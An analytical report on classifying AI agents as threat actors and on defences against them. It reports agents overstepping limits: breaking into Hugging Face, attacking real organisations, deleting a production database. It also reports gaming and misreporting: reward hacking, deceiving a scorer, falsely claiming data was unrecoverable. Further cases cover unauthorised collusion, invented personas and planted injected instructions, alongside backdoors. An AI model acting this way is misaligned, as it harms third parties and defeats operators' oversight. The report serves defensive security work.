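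Chu has better arguments for the weaker claim that testing can miss the threat. The survey divides agentic insiders into two kinds. A dormant agent carries a hidden trigger introduced during training and behaves normally until the trigger occurs. Testers can't try every possible trigger because the number is unlimited. A drifting agent changes gradually through what it encounters after deployment, so testing it beforehand can't detect those changes.

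Neither kind fits the definition perfectly. If an attacker planted the trigger, the dormant agent is a poisoned model, as in version (a) of the backup example, and an adversary was involved. Drift happens after deployment, but Chu describes the insider threat as arising from training. Chu recommends monitoring an agent's behaviour over many sessions to detect drift, and studying the model's internal workings to find hidden triggers. Developers could examine those workings before release, so the claim that no evaluation can succeed applies at most to behavioural tests.

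### The argument from intent

Simulations can show a model choosing a harmful step, but someone who reserves "threat actor" for parties with intent can accept every result and still refuse the label. The argument runs:

1. A threat actor must have intent.
2. AI systems have no intent, or none that anyone can show.
3. Therefore, AI systems are not threat actors.

**Does a threat actor need intent?** Security teams already plan for insiders who cause harm without meaning to. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition of an insider threat includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", and Pistillo and colleagues cite other official guidance that covers carelessness and mistakes. An employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address has no hostile intent, but an insider programme would still try to prevent the error.

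One can reply that preparing for careless employees does not make them threat actors. If the term requires an intent to harm, as it does for Lee and in STIX, the premise is true by definition, and careless employees are not counterexamples. But that definition leaves a security team with no word for the source of harm in version (d).

"Negligent" doesn't quite describe the cost-cutting agent either, because a negligent employee overlooks something, and the agent chose the deletion. The agent is more like a manager who skips safety checks to meet a production quota. The manager doesn't want an accident, but will probably skip the next check too if the quota stays the same, so an employer who treats this as forgetfulness and sends a reminder has misunderstood the problem. The negligent insider category therefore shows that security planning can account for harm without malice, but it doesn't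 cover a party that deliberately takes a harmful shortcut.

If intent requires a conscious desire, observing an AI agent's behaviour is unlikely to settle whether it has intent. Threat analysts usually use the concept more practically, to work out what an opponent will go after and whether it will try again when a defence stops it.

For that purpose, it may be enough that the agent consistently chooses means to an objective. If the storage service blocks the agent from deleting the backups and the agent tries one workaround after another, the company can reasonably expect another attempt without deciding whether the agent wants anything. Richard Werner, a consultant at Trend Micro, writes in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that such agents are not malicious by design. He calls them "goal-pursuing systems" and says the danger lies in the gap between an objective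 and how people would want an agent to pursue it.

The more routes a system can find to the same result, the more useful it is to predict its behaviour from its objective. A thermostat could also be said to pursue a goal, but it has only one response to a cold room, and if the boiler fails it will not look for another source of heat. The difference is a matter of degree, so it gives no exact point at which a system becomes an actor.

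The other half of the premise is that nobody can show an AI system's intent, but if that requires direct proof, the same is true of human attackers. Investigators infer a burglar's purpose from the tools he carried and the rooms he searched. Lynch and colleagues use comparable evidence to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. They examine what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

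These inferences are less reliable for a model than for a burglar. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice, and investigators know a lot about why people steal but much less about why models act as they do. A single transcript in which a model seems to plot against its owners is therefore weak evidence, and it is the kind of anecdote that *Lessons from a Chimp* warns about. Repeated trials help more. A company could run its storage agent many times on a copy of the system, varying the cost target, the permissions and the wording of the request to see which change stops the deletions.

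The argument from intent therefore succeeds for definitions that require malice, but it does not justify leaving the agent's objective out of a threat model. An analyst who prefers such a definition can keep it and record the objective separately.

### Does the label excuse the developer?

Calling an agent a threat actor might also make its developer or operator look like a bystander. A company whose agent broke into another firm could say that the AI had acted on its own, much as it might blame a hacker. In a TechRadar article about a 2026 intrusion by an agent that had escaped from an internal test, Werner accepts that such a statement can be true but argues that it is "irrelevant to the question of who is responsible". He holds the company responsible for building a system that could act autonomously, testing it with reduced safeguards and failing to contain it. He adds that nobody would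 excuse a bank because its fraud-detection software had frozen every customer's account.

On this view, cause and accountability are separate questions. A dog can cause an injury that its owner has to pay for, and employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work. Naming the dog or the employee as the cause does not release the owner or the employer. Similarly, an incident report can state that the storage agent selected the deletion and still hold the operator accountable for giving it a cost target and the right to delete backups.

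The two questions are harder to separate in a real investigation than in principle. Chu describes a chain that runs from the developer through the operator and the user to the agent and its tools. When harm follows 30 steps of reasoning and 12 tool calls, no single link is obviously responsible. Attackers could exploit this by designing attacks that spread responsibility as widely as possible, and a company could use the same confusion to avoid blame.

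An incident report with a single box for "threat actor" forces the investigator to choose between the agent and the people behind it. If the investigator names only the agent, the company may replace the model and give the new one the same cost target. Naming only the operator may lead the company to reprimand an employee but keep running an agent that would make the same choice for someone else. Separate boxes for what selected the harmful step, who set the objective and who granted the permissions would avoid both mistakes.

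## How the frameworks classify recent incidents

Investigators can apply the frameworks' categories to five incidents from 2025 and 2026. In two, an AI agent caused a loss during its ordinary work. In the other three, testers told AI agents to attack a practice target, and the agents went on to attack real people or organisations.

### Two losses without an attacker

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live production database of an application it was helping to build. The user, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, said he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. He also said it wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

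This is OWASP's own example of a rogue agent (ASI10), but in their launch post Sotiropoulos and colleagues don't say which facts show misalignment, concealment or self-directed action. The agent's false statement about recovery might have been concealment or simply an invented answer. Lemkin's account shows that he hadn't authorised the deletion, but not why the agent carried it out. If the agent deleted the data to get its program working, it was an actor under the target, tool and actor test. If it mistook the live database for a test copy, the deletion was a fault.

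The same OWASP post describes tool misuse (ASI02) as agents bending legitimate tools "into destructive outputs" and cites the assistant Amazon Q as an example. That description fits the Replit case equally well, but OWASP's threat guide classifies that case as a supply chain attack.

The second case comes from Mandiant, a security business owned by Google. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

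The company had presumably authorised the agent to make such calls, but no limit on their number or cost stopped it in time. Mandiant's case study shows that weak controls can cause harm without an attacker. Under the test, this was a fault, because repeating a call thousands of times did not help the agent finish the accounts. If the agent had registered that it had already made the call, it would have had no reason to make it again.

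### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software to break into and a "flag" to retrieve as proof of success. OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack those practice targets, but not to use the open internet, contact one another or access another company's systems. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left out the filters it uses in public products in order to measure their full ability.

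The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

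Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

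METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort. The agents seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls this the most common reason agents gave for joining, alongside finding solutions and obtaining credentials for shared use. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after test solutions, and in August it still described looking up solutions as a primary driver. Both motives amount to cheating on the test, but they predict different behavior. Agents that want answers should lose interest in a system that holds none, while agents that want to understand the scorer may search anything that contains records of earlier tests.

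The agents count as actors, even though they attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they got the flag, and had they known this, they would have had no reason to attack. The attack was still deliberate rather than a fault, because they were mistaken about whether it would help, not about whether it was part of the task. METR found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. They thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

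This finding has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying about 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents it called "often-unreliable" to read them. It could not run the internal research model that was mainly involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says any removal it considered important was explained. The finding about motive also rests largely on the agents' written reasoning.

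### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents solve a security challenge on each, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

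On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Its investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The figures for the last row, and for the runs in which Mythos 5 took such actions, come from subtracting the other figures from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
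|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but these rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

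In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's own set-up contributed in some runs, where a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. In other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond that scope.

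The agent looks like a threat actor because it chose to use deception to solve the challenge. But AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, its behaviour would be closer to a fault, because deceiving an imaginary maintainer could be a legitimate move in a security exercise.

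### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes attacks on three organisations, the earliest in April. The models had to find a flag hidden on another machine. The prompt told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to look, so in effect it told the models to attack any system they could reach.

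The models reacted differently when they saw signs that the targets were real.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials it had taken from a security company | Considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
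| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, likewise attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. The OECD does not treat the monitor's entries as its official view.

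However, one label does not fit all three models. The research model's break-in was a fault, because the model stopped once it learned that the system was real. Opus 4.7 continued after learning this. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which would still be a mistake about the task. Anthropic's analysis gives this explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but its account of the incident mentions such reasoning in only those two, so Opus 4.7 may have been a threat actor in the other two.

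Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the possibility that it was on the real internet on weak grounds, for example by treating the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them. This false belief makes the break-in look like a fault, but the model also used it to justify continuing. Anthropic says the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

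### The five cases in four frameworks

The table compares the cases with MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's entries on excessive agency and rogue agents (ASI10), and MAESTRO. Only OWASP's listing of the Replit case under ASI10 is a published classification. Every other cell is this report's interpretation.

| Case | ATLAS | Excessive agency | ASI10 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No place, because there was no adversary | Yes, as a component with too much power | **Published:** yes, as a self-directed agent | No close entry, so no role |
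| Accounting agent | No place, because there was no adversary | Yes, as a malfunctioning component | Doubtful; at most a faulty agent | No close entry, so no role |
| Hugging Face | Partly, if the agents themselves can be the adversary | Partly, as components that gained powers nobody had given them | Yes, as actors | Yes, as actors, under goal misalignment cascades and privilege escalation |
| AISI | Partly, if the agent itself can be the adversary | Yes, as a component with more internet access than it needed | Yes, as an actor, if it knew the people were real | Partly, as an actor whose instructions reached later agents |
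| Anthropic | Little, because the methods were mostly conventional hacking | Yes, as a component with access nobody meant to give it | Depends on the run: an actor or a faulty agent | Locates the open connection, but has no close entry for the false belief |

The AISI incident fits ATLAS better than the backup example, in which the cost-cutting agent's purpose did not match any technique. AISI's agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and execute them. This is indirect prompt injection, with the same purpose an attacker would have. The wording of the techniques doesn't rule out an AI system as the "adversary", so MITRE could record the incident under an existing technique if it accepted this new kind of adversary.

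Every case fits the excessive agency entry at least partly, but this entry is the least informative about what happened. An analyst could record both the accounting loop and the AISI agent's deception as failures in which an agent had more freedom than its task required. The unbounded consumption entry in the same OWASP list describes the loop more precisely. The Hugging Face case shows a limit of the excessive agency entry, which concerns powers that a developer gives to an agent. OpenAI's agents got many of their powers by finding exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws. A review of the permissions OpenAI had granted would not have listed those powers.

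OWASP's ASI10 category fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI named four patterns of misalignment behind the breach: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Reward hacking matches a pattern that vendors list under ASI10, and unauthorised communication resembles the collusion they describe. OpenAI did not classify the breach under ASI10.

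The fourth pattern closely matches what MAESTRO calls goal misalignment cascades. In one example from OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Unlike the cost-cutting agent, which worked alone, these agents spread an unauthorised goal among hundreds of others.

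### What the victim sees and what the developer sees

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an intrusion that an autonomous agent system ran from end to end. The company called the intruder "the attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not yet know where the agents came from or which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

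This was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events that showed what the agents did, but not whom they were working for. An analyst with only those records would probably have classified the agents as the tool of an unknown criminal or state. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the events were the result of a test that had gone wrong.

OpenAI had evidence that Hugging Face lacked, including the prompts, the test settings and the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was also a victim. The agents had legitimate access to its service for installing software packages and went on to gain administrator access to one of its research clusters. As insider programmes define the terms, the agents were insiders at OpenAI and outsiders at Hugging Face within the same fortnight.

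"Insider" and "outsider" therefore describe whether an organisation has given an agent access, while "actor" depends on whose purpose a step serves. The two companies could disagree about whether the threat came from inside or outside and still agree that the agents were actors, because neither wanted the break-in.

The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked would have seen even less. Anthropic reached two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. Their logs would have shown an unknown intruder exploiting basic weaknesses, but not that the intruder believed it was in a simulation. That belief helps Anthropic explain the model's choices, but the victims had to replace the same credentials either way.

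Early accounts of motive also need checking against later evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models might not have considered their work cheating. This conflicts with METR's later finding that agents had discussed cheating openly in their messages and reasoning. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That view is compatible with METR's findings, since the agents were seeking information rather than trying to cause damage.

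The Cloud Security Alliance called the breach the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, adopting the victim's view of the event and the developer's view of its cause. "First" reflects the order of disclosure more than the order of events. Anthropic's earliest break-ins happened in April, about three months before the breach, but became public only on 30 July, three days after the Alliance released its post-mortem.

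### Partly tool, partly actor

As the Alliance states, no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had directed its agents to attack a practice target, as AISI and Anthropic had directed theirs. As long as an agent attacks that target, it is the testers' tool and harms nobody. It becomes an actor when it chooses a harmful step that the testers did not want.

That change is easiest to identify in OpenAI's test, where agents worked around barriers meant to isolate them. AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of the test environment, although one used the anonymity network Tor to get around some network restrictions on GitHub. The change came when they used the connection against real people. Anthropic's models also had an open connection, but their prompt described everything they could reach as part of a simulation. In most of their runs,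 they may not have recognized that anything lay outside it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, so one could argue that they were OpenAI's tools even then. But OpenAI ran the test to measure how well its models could exploit software, and a model that tricks the scorer spoils the measurement. The attack served the objective as the agents understood it but defeated OpenAI's reason for setting it. The cost-cutting agent did much the same when it deleted the backups.

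A better objection starts from the agents' instructions, which were to break into computers, whereas nobody asks a storage agent to destroy data. Werner, the Trend Micro consultant, argues in TechRadar that an agent told to find and exploit vulnerabilities doesn't inherently know where the test ends and the real internet begins. This explains the behavior of the research model in Anthropic's tests well, but it explains that of OpenAI's agents much less well, because many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope before they joined in.

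An agent can also be another agent's tool. METR identified one agent as a key coordinator that assigned hundreds of pieces of work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. The test does not require an outside party to be human, so the agent that obeyed the "GO" message was arguably a tool of the agent that sent it. Investigators traditionally follow such a chain of orders back to a person, but the chain behind the break-in would end with another AI agent.

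### The case for operator error

All five incidents also support a simpler explanation, which is that the people who set up the agents made mistakes. Nobody gave the accounting agent an effective spending limit or blocked Replit's agent from deleting live data. The three testing organisations ran powerful models without the safeguards that customers get.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. When it repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to this test, but found that doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related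 security incident in July did not know what this meant.

AISI and Anthropic describe similar lapses. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and that a clearer prompt would probably have kept its models off the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, and that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Without such instructions, it is hard to say that an agent exceeded its authorised scope.

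On this view, the threat source would count as accidental under NIST's scheme, and an entry for rogue agents would distract from the configuration that needed fixing. The accounting loop and the research model's break-in fit this view almost completely, because a working limit would have stopped the loop and accurate information did stop the research model.

In the AISI and Hugging Face cases, operator error explains why the harmful steps were possible but not why particular agents took them. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, judged the activity wrong and declined to take part. The agents that joined the attack spent days searching for a way through, unlike a passive hazard such as a chemical leak.

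Unreliable components often fail only some of the time, even under the same conditions, so variation alone doesn't rule out the operator-error reading or make a system an actor. The stronger evidence for treating some agents as actors is that they considered the rules, recognised that a step broke them, and chose it for what it would gain them. The accounting agent's loop involved no such choice, as far as Mandiant's case study shows.

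The available evidence is not enough to weigh the two causes precisely. METR examined the agents' reasoning, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from its review, so the comparison with ChatGPT's set-up relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI accepted both explanations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's technical report, says OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

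## What each role implies for defences

A company that expects attacks on its storage agent needs to protect the agent, and if the agent might choose harmful steps itself, the company also needs to protect its systems from the agent. Some measures help with both, but others help with only one. For example, a filter that scans documents for hidden instructions won't catch an agent that decides on its own to delete the backups to save money.

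### Defences for each role

The table matches each role to its main defences. Excessive agency is a vulnerability rather than a role, but it has its own row because too much power makes the damage worse, whatever the cause.

| Situation | Main defences | Backup example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a target | Protected training data, weights and inputs | (a) Poisoned model |
| The system is a tool | Separating instructions from data, and authorising each action | (b) Planted instruction |
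| The system has too much power | Least privilege and least agency | (c) Misread request |
| The system is an actor | Limits that don't rely on its cooperation, records it can't alter, monitoring over time, and revocable credentials | (d) Cost-cutting |

Much of the official advice on these measures comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guide with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

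**Protecting a target.** A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who can change the weights or the training data can change the agent, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The guide recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. That check can detect tampering after the company has approved the agent, but it would not detect the poisoned model in version (a). The attacker corrupted the training data before the model was finished, so the corrupted model is the one the company expects. The company would have to check where the data came from.

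To keep an agent from becoming an attacker's tool, the guide advises developers to arrange the model's input in a clear hierarchy, so that the operator's instructions outrank a sentence in a document. The model has to apply this hierarchy itself and may still follow the document, so a second defence checks each action outside the model. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only once. Checking every request could have stopped the attacker from reaching customers' accounts.

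The confused deputy shows that checking the agent's permissions is not enough. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that an account may have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it. The guide recommends cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. If the storage service deleted files only on an order signed by an employee, it would refuse the planted instruction, because an outsider cannot produce that signature. The signature would help less in version (c), where an employee asked the agent to clear out old files and the agent applied the request to the backups.

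**Limiting an over-empowered agent.** Least privilege restricts an agent's permissions to those its task needs, so the storage agent could delete temporary files but not backups. Least agency restricts its autonomy to what the task needs, so the agent would propose a list of deletions and wait for an employee to approve them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

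Neither rule depends on why an agent might do harm. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, for instance because its permissions are too broad.

**Containing an actor.** Defences against an actor have to work even if the agent is looking for a way round them. A storage service that refuses to delete backups still works if the agent ignores an instruction never to delete them. The instruction is worth writing because it may prevent a misunderstanding, but the company should not count it as a barrier. For the same reason, the guide recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise, an agent trying to cut costs could decide that deleting the backups is too minor to need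 approval.

Investigators need records that the agent can't alter. The guide recommends isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Even a protected log can mislead if it only stores the agent's description of its work. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events. CISA was writing about AI tools that help analyse logs, but the distinction applies here too. The agent's morning summary is only a claim about what happened, so investigators need the storage service's list of deleted files as evidence.

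Monitoring over time can catch harm that no single action reveals. The storage agent might shorten the backups' retention period one week and switch off the job that creates new backups the next. The guide suggests comparing an agent's active objective with an approved baseline, which could expose a hijacked agent but would miss the cost-cutting agent, whose objective is the approved one. The guide's advice to flag differences between stated intentions and observed behaviour would work better if the agent had described the backups as "redundant copies". The company could also monitor the result it cares about by regularly testing how many backups it can restore.

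Revocable credentials let defenders remove an agent's access without first finding every process it has started. The guide recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and letting them expire when the job is done. Keys to another company's service are harder to revoke. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, which says that only the issuer can cancel such a key. The account holder has to request it, and may not know that the key has leaked. Delay is harmful because agents work fast. In BeyondTrust's research, coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request.

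### Which rogue-agent mitigations assume an actor

OWASP's entry on rogue agents (ASI10) covers both hijacked and self-directed agents, so its mitigations have to address both. Aikido summarises them as strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches. PointGuard AI, which sells products for this risk, also offers cryptographic identities, trust scores based on behaviour, and signed "behavioral manifests", presumably statements of how each agent should behave. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

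| Mitigation | Does it assume that the agent is an actor? |
|---|---|
| Strict governance | No. Any software needs an owner and rules for its use. |
| Sandboxing | Not necessarily. It also contains mistakes and hijacked agents. |
| Behavioural monitoring | Partly. It assumes that an agent with valid permissions can still do harm, for whatever reason. |
| Kill switches | Partly. A runaway loop needs one too, but with an actor the switch must be out of the agent's reach. |
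| Cryptographic identity | No. It mainly guards against impostors. |
| Behavioural trust scores | Yes. They treat the agent as a party that has to earn trust by its conduct. |
| Signed manifests | Partly. The signature guards against tampering, and the content gives monitors a standard of behaviour. |

A company can build most of these measures whether or not it treats the AI system as a threat actor, but they need to be stronger if it does. A sandbox designed for mistakes only has to stop an agent from leaving by accident. If the agent may search for a way out, as OpenAI's test agents did, the sandbox has to withstand that search.

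Trust scores fit an actor best in principle, but they can create false confidence. The cost-cutting agent might earn a high score through months of harmless savings before it deletes the backups. Neither vendor's list includes correcting the agent's objective, which would remove the cost-cutting agent's reason to delete backups.

### An example with invented numbers

The mix of causes determines how much each defence is worth. In an example with invented figures, a company's agents take 100 harmful actions a year, each costing $10,000, for a total loss of $1 million. Hijacking causes 40 of these actions, error causes 40, and the agents' own choices cause 20.

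The company can install a filter that stops 80% of hijacks, or a permission limit that blocks half of all harmful actions. The filter stops 32 actions and saves $320,000. The limit stops 50 and saves $500,000 if nobody gets round it, but hijackers and self-directed agents may. If they do so for half of their blocked actions, 15 of the 50 happen anyway and the saving falls to $350,000.

| Cause | Harmful actions | Stopped by the filter | Blocked by the limit | Happen by another route | Stopped by the limit in the end |
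|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 40 | 32 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Error | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent's own choice | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 50 | 15 | 35 |

Errors do not look for another route, so the example counts every blocked error as prevented.

The saving from the limit is

S = L × b × [E + (1 − r)(H + A)]

where L is the loss per action, b is the share of actions the limit blocks, and r is the share of blocked actions for which hijackers and self-directed agents find another route. H, E and A are the numbers of actions caused by hijacking, error and the agents' own choices. With the figures above, this gives $10,000 × 0.5 × [40 + 0.5 × 60] = $350,000. If r rises to 0.6, the limit saves $320,000, the same as the filter. Above that, the filter saves more.

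The result also depends on what the agents do. If they read nothing from outside the company, there might be no hijacks. The filter would then save nothing, but the limit would still save $250,000. With the original mix, a company that used both measures would save $590,000, assuming the limit works as well against the eight hijacks the filter missed as against the others. That may be optimistic if the attackers who get past a filter are also the most skilled.

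Assuming equal losses is another simplification, because a hijacker who wants to hurt the company may pick the most damaging action available, while an error may do a little damage or a lot. A company can do this calculation only if its incident records show causes, and a code for rogue agents or excessive agency doesn't show them.

### Agents as distinct principals

The May 2026 guide advises developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. In access control, a principal is an entity with its own identity, so administrators can grant it rights and the system can attribute actions to it. The organisation keeps a registry of these identities and their roles, refuses access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and periodically compares it with the agents actually running. If one agent delegates work to another without prior approval, the delegation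 needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

If the agent that inherits a finance director's rights were a distinct principal, the access log would list the agent's actions under its own name instead of hers, and administrators could cancel its keys without locking her out. The article that Lebanon24 summarises suggests a practical test of readiness based on how quickly an organisation can list every credential an agent could use and separate the user's actions from those the agent took in the user's name.

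A principal is not necessarily an actor under the target, tool and actor test. In all four versions of the backup deletion, the log would record the same agent but not whose aim the deletion served. A separate identity does not make the agent responsible either. According to the guide, organisations should define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies.

The guide divides risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Self-directed harm comes under behaviour. In one example, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts, which makes it an actor under the test. But in the scenario that opens this group, the agent is an attacker's tool. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent, which has the necessary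 permissions, does both.

"Rogue agents" appears under structure instead, and the guide describes only compromised agents in multi-agent systems, much as OWASP's earlier threat T13 did. A reader who looks up the term will therefore not find the uptime agent. However, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which helped write the guide, knows that such behaviour needs attention. In August 2026, it cited the section on goal misalignment in its advice on the gym-booking assistant, which had reserved classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, a removal it could not reverse.

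The guide's broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would have protected the company in all four versions by keeping the storage agent away from the backups. The advice may be hard to follow, since the guide says agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. For organisations that accept more risk, it recommends putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. If the storage service kept deleted files for 30 days, the company could recover from any of the four deletions, provided the agent could not shorten that period to save money.

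### NIST's new category of incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in which advanced agents do things nobody told them to do. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agentic AI. The May guide came earlier, but the October document does define a new category of incident.

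In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These explicit or implicit measures define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target.

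This is close to the distinction between target, tool and actor. According to a footnote, actions resulting from an adversary's prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed. The planted instruction (b) therefore falls outside the definition, and so does the poisoned model (a) if the attacker gave it a backdoor. The cost-cutting deletion (d) falls inside, because an operator who asks for a smaller bill implicitly expects to keep working backups. The misread request (c) probably falls inside too, since nobody told the agent to delete the backups. The definition separates incidents with an attacker from incidents without one, but it does not separate faults from cases where the system is the actor.

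The practices follow an incident through five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Limited access and clear instructions would help with any agent. Other practices make most sense if the agent may work against its operator:

- Operators should assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.
- They should pay particular attention to channels for copying model weights. The usual fear is that an outsider will steal the weights, but here the agent itself might copy them.
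- They should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gained access beyond its bounds.
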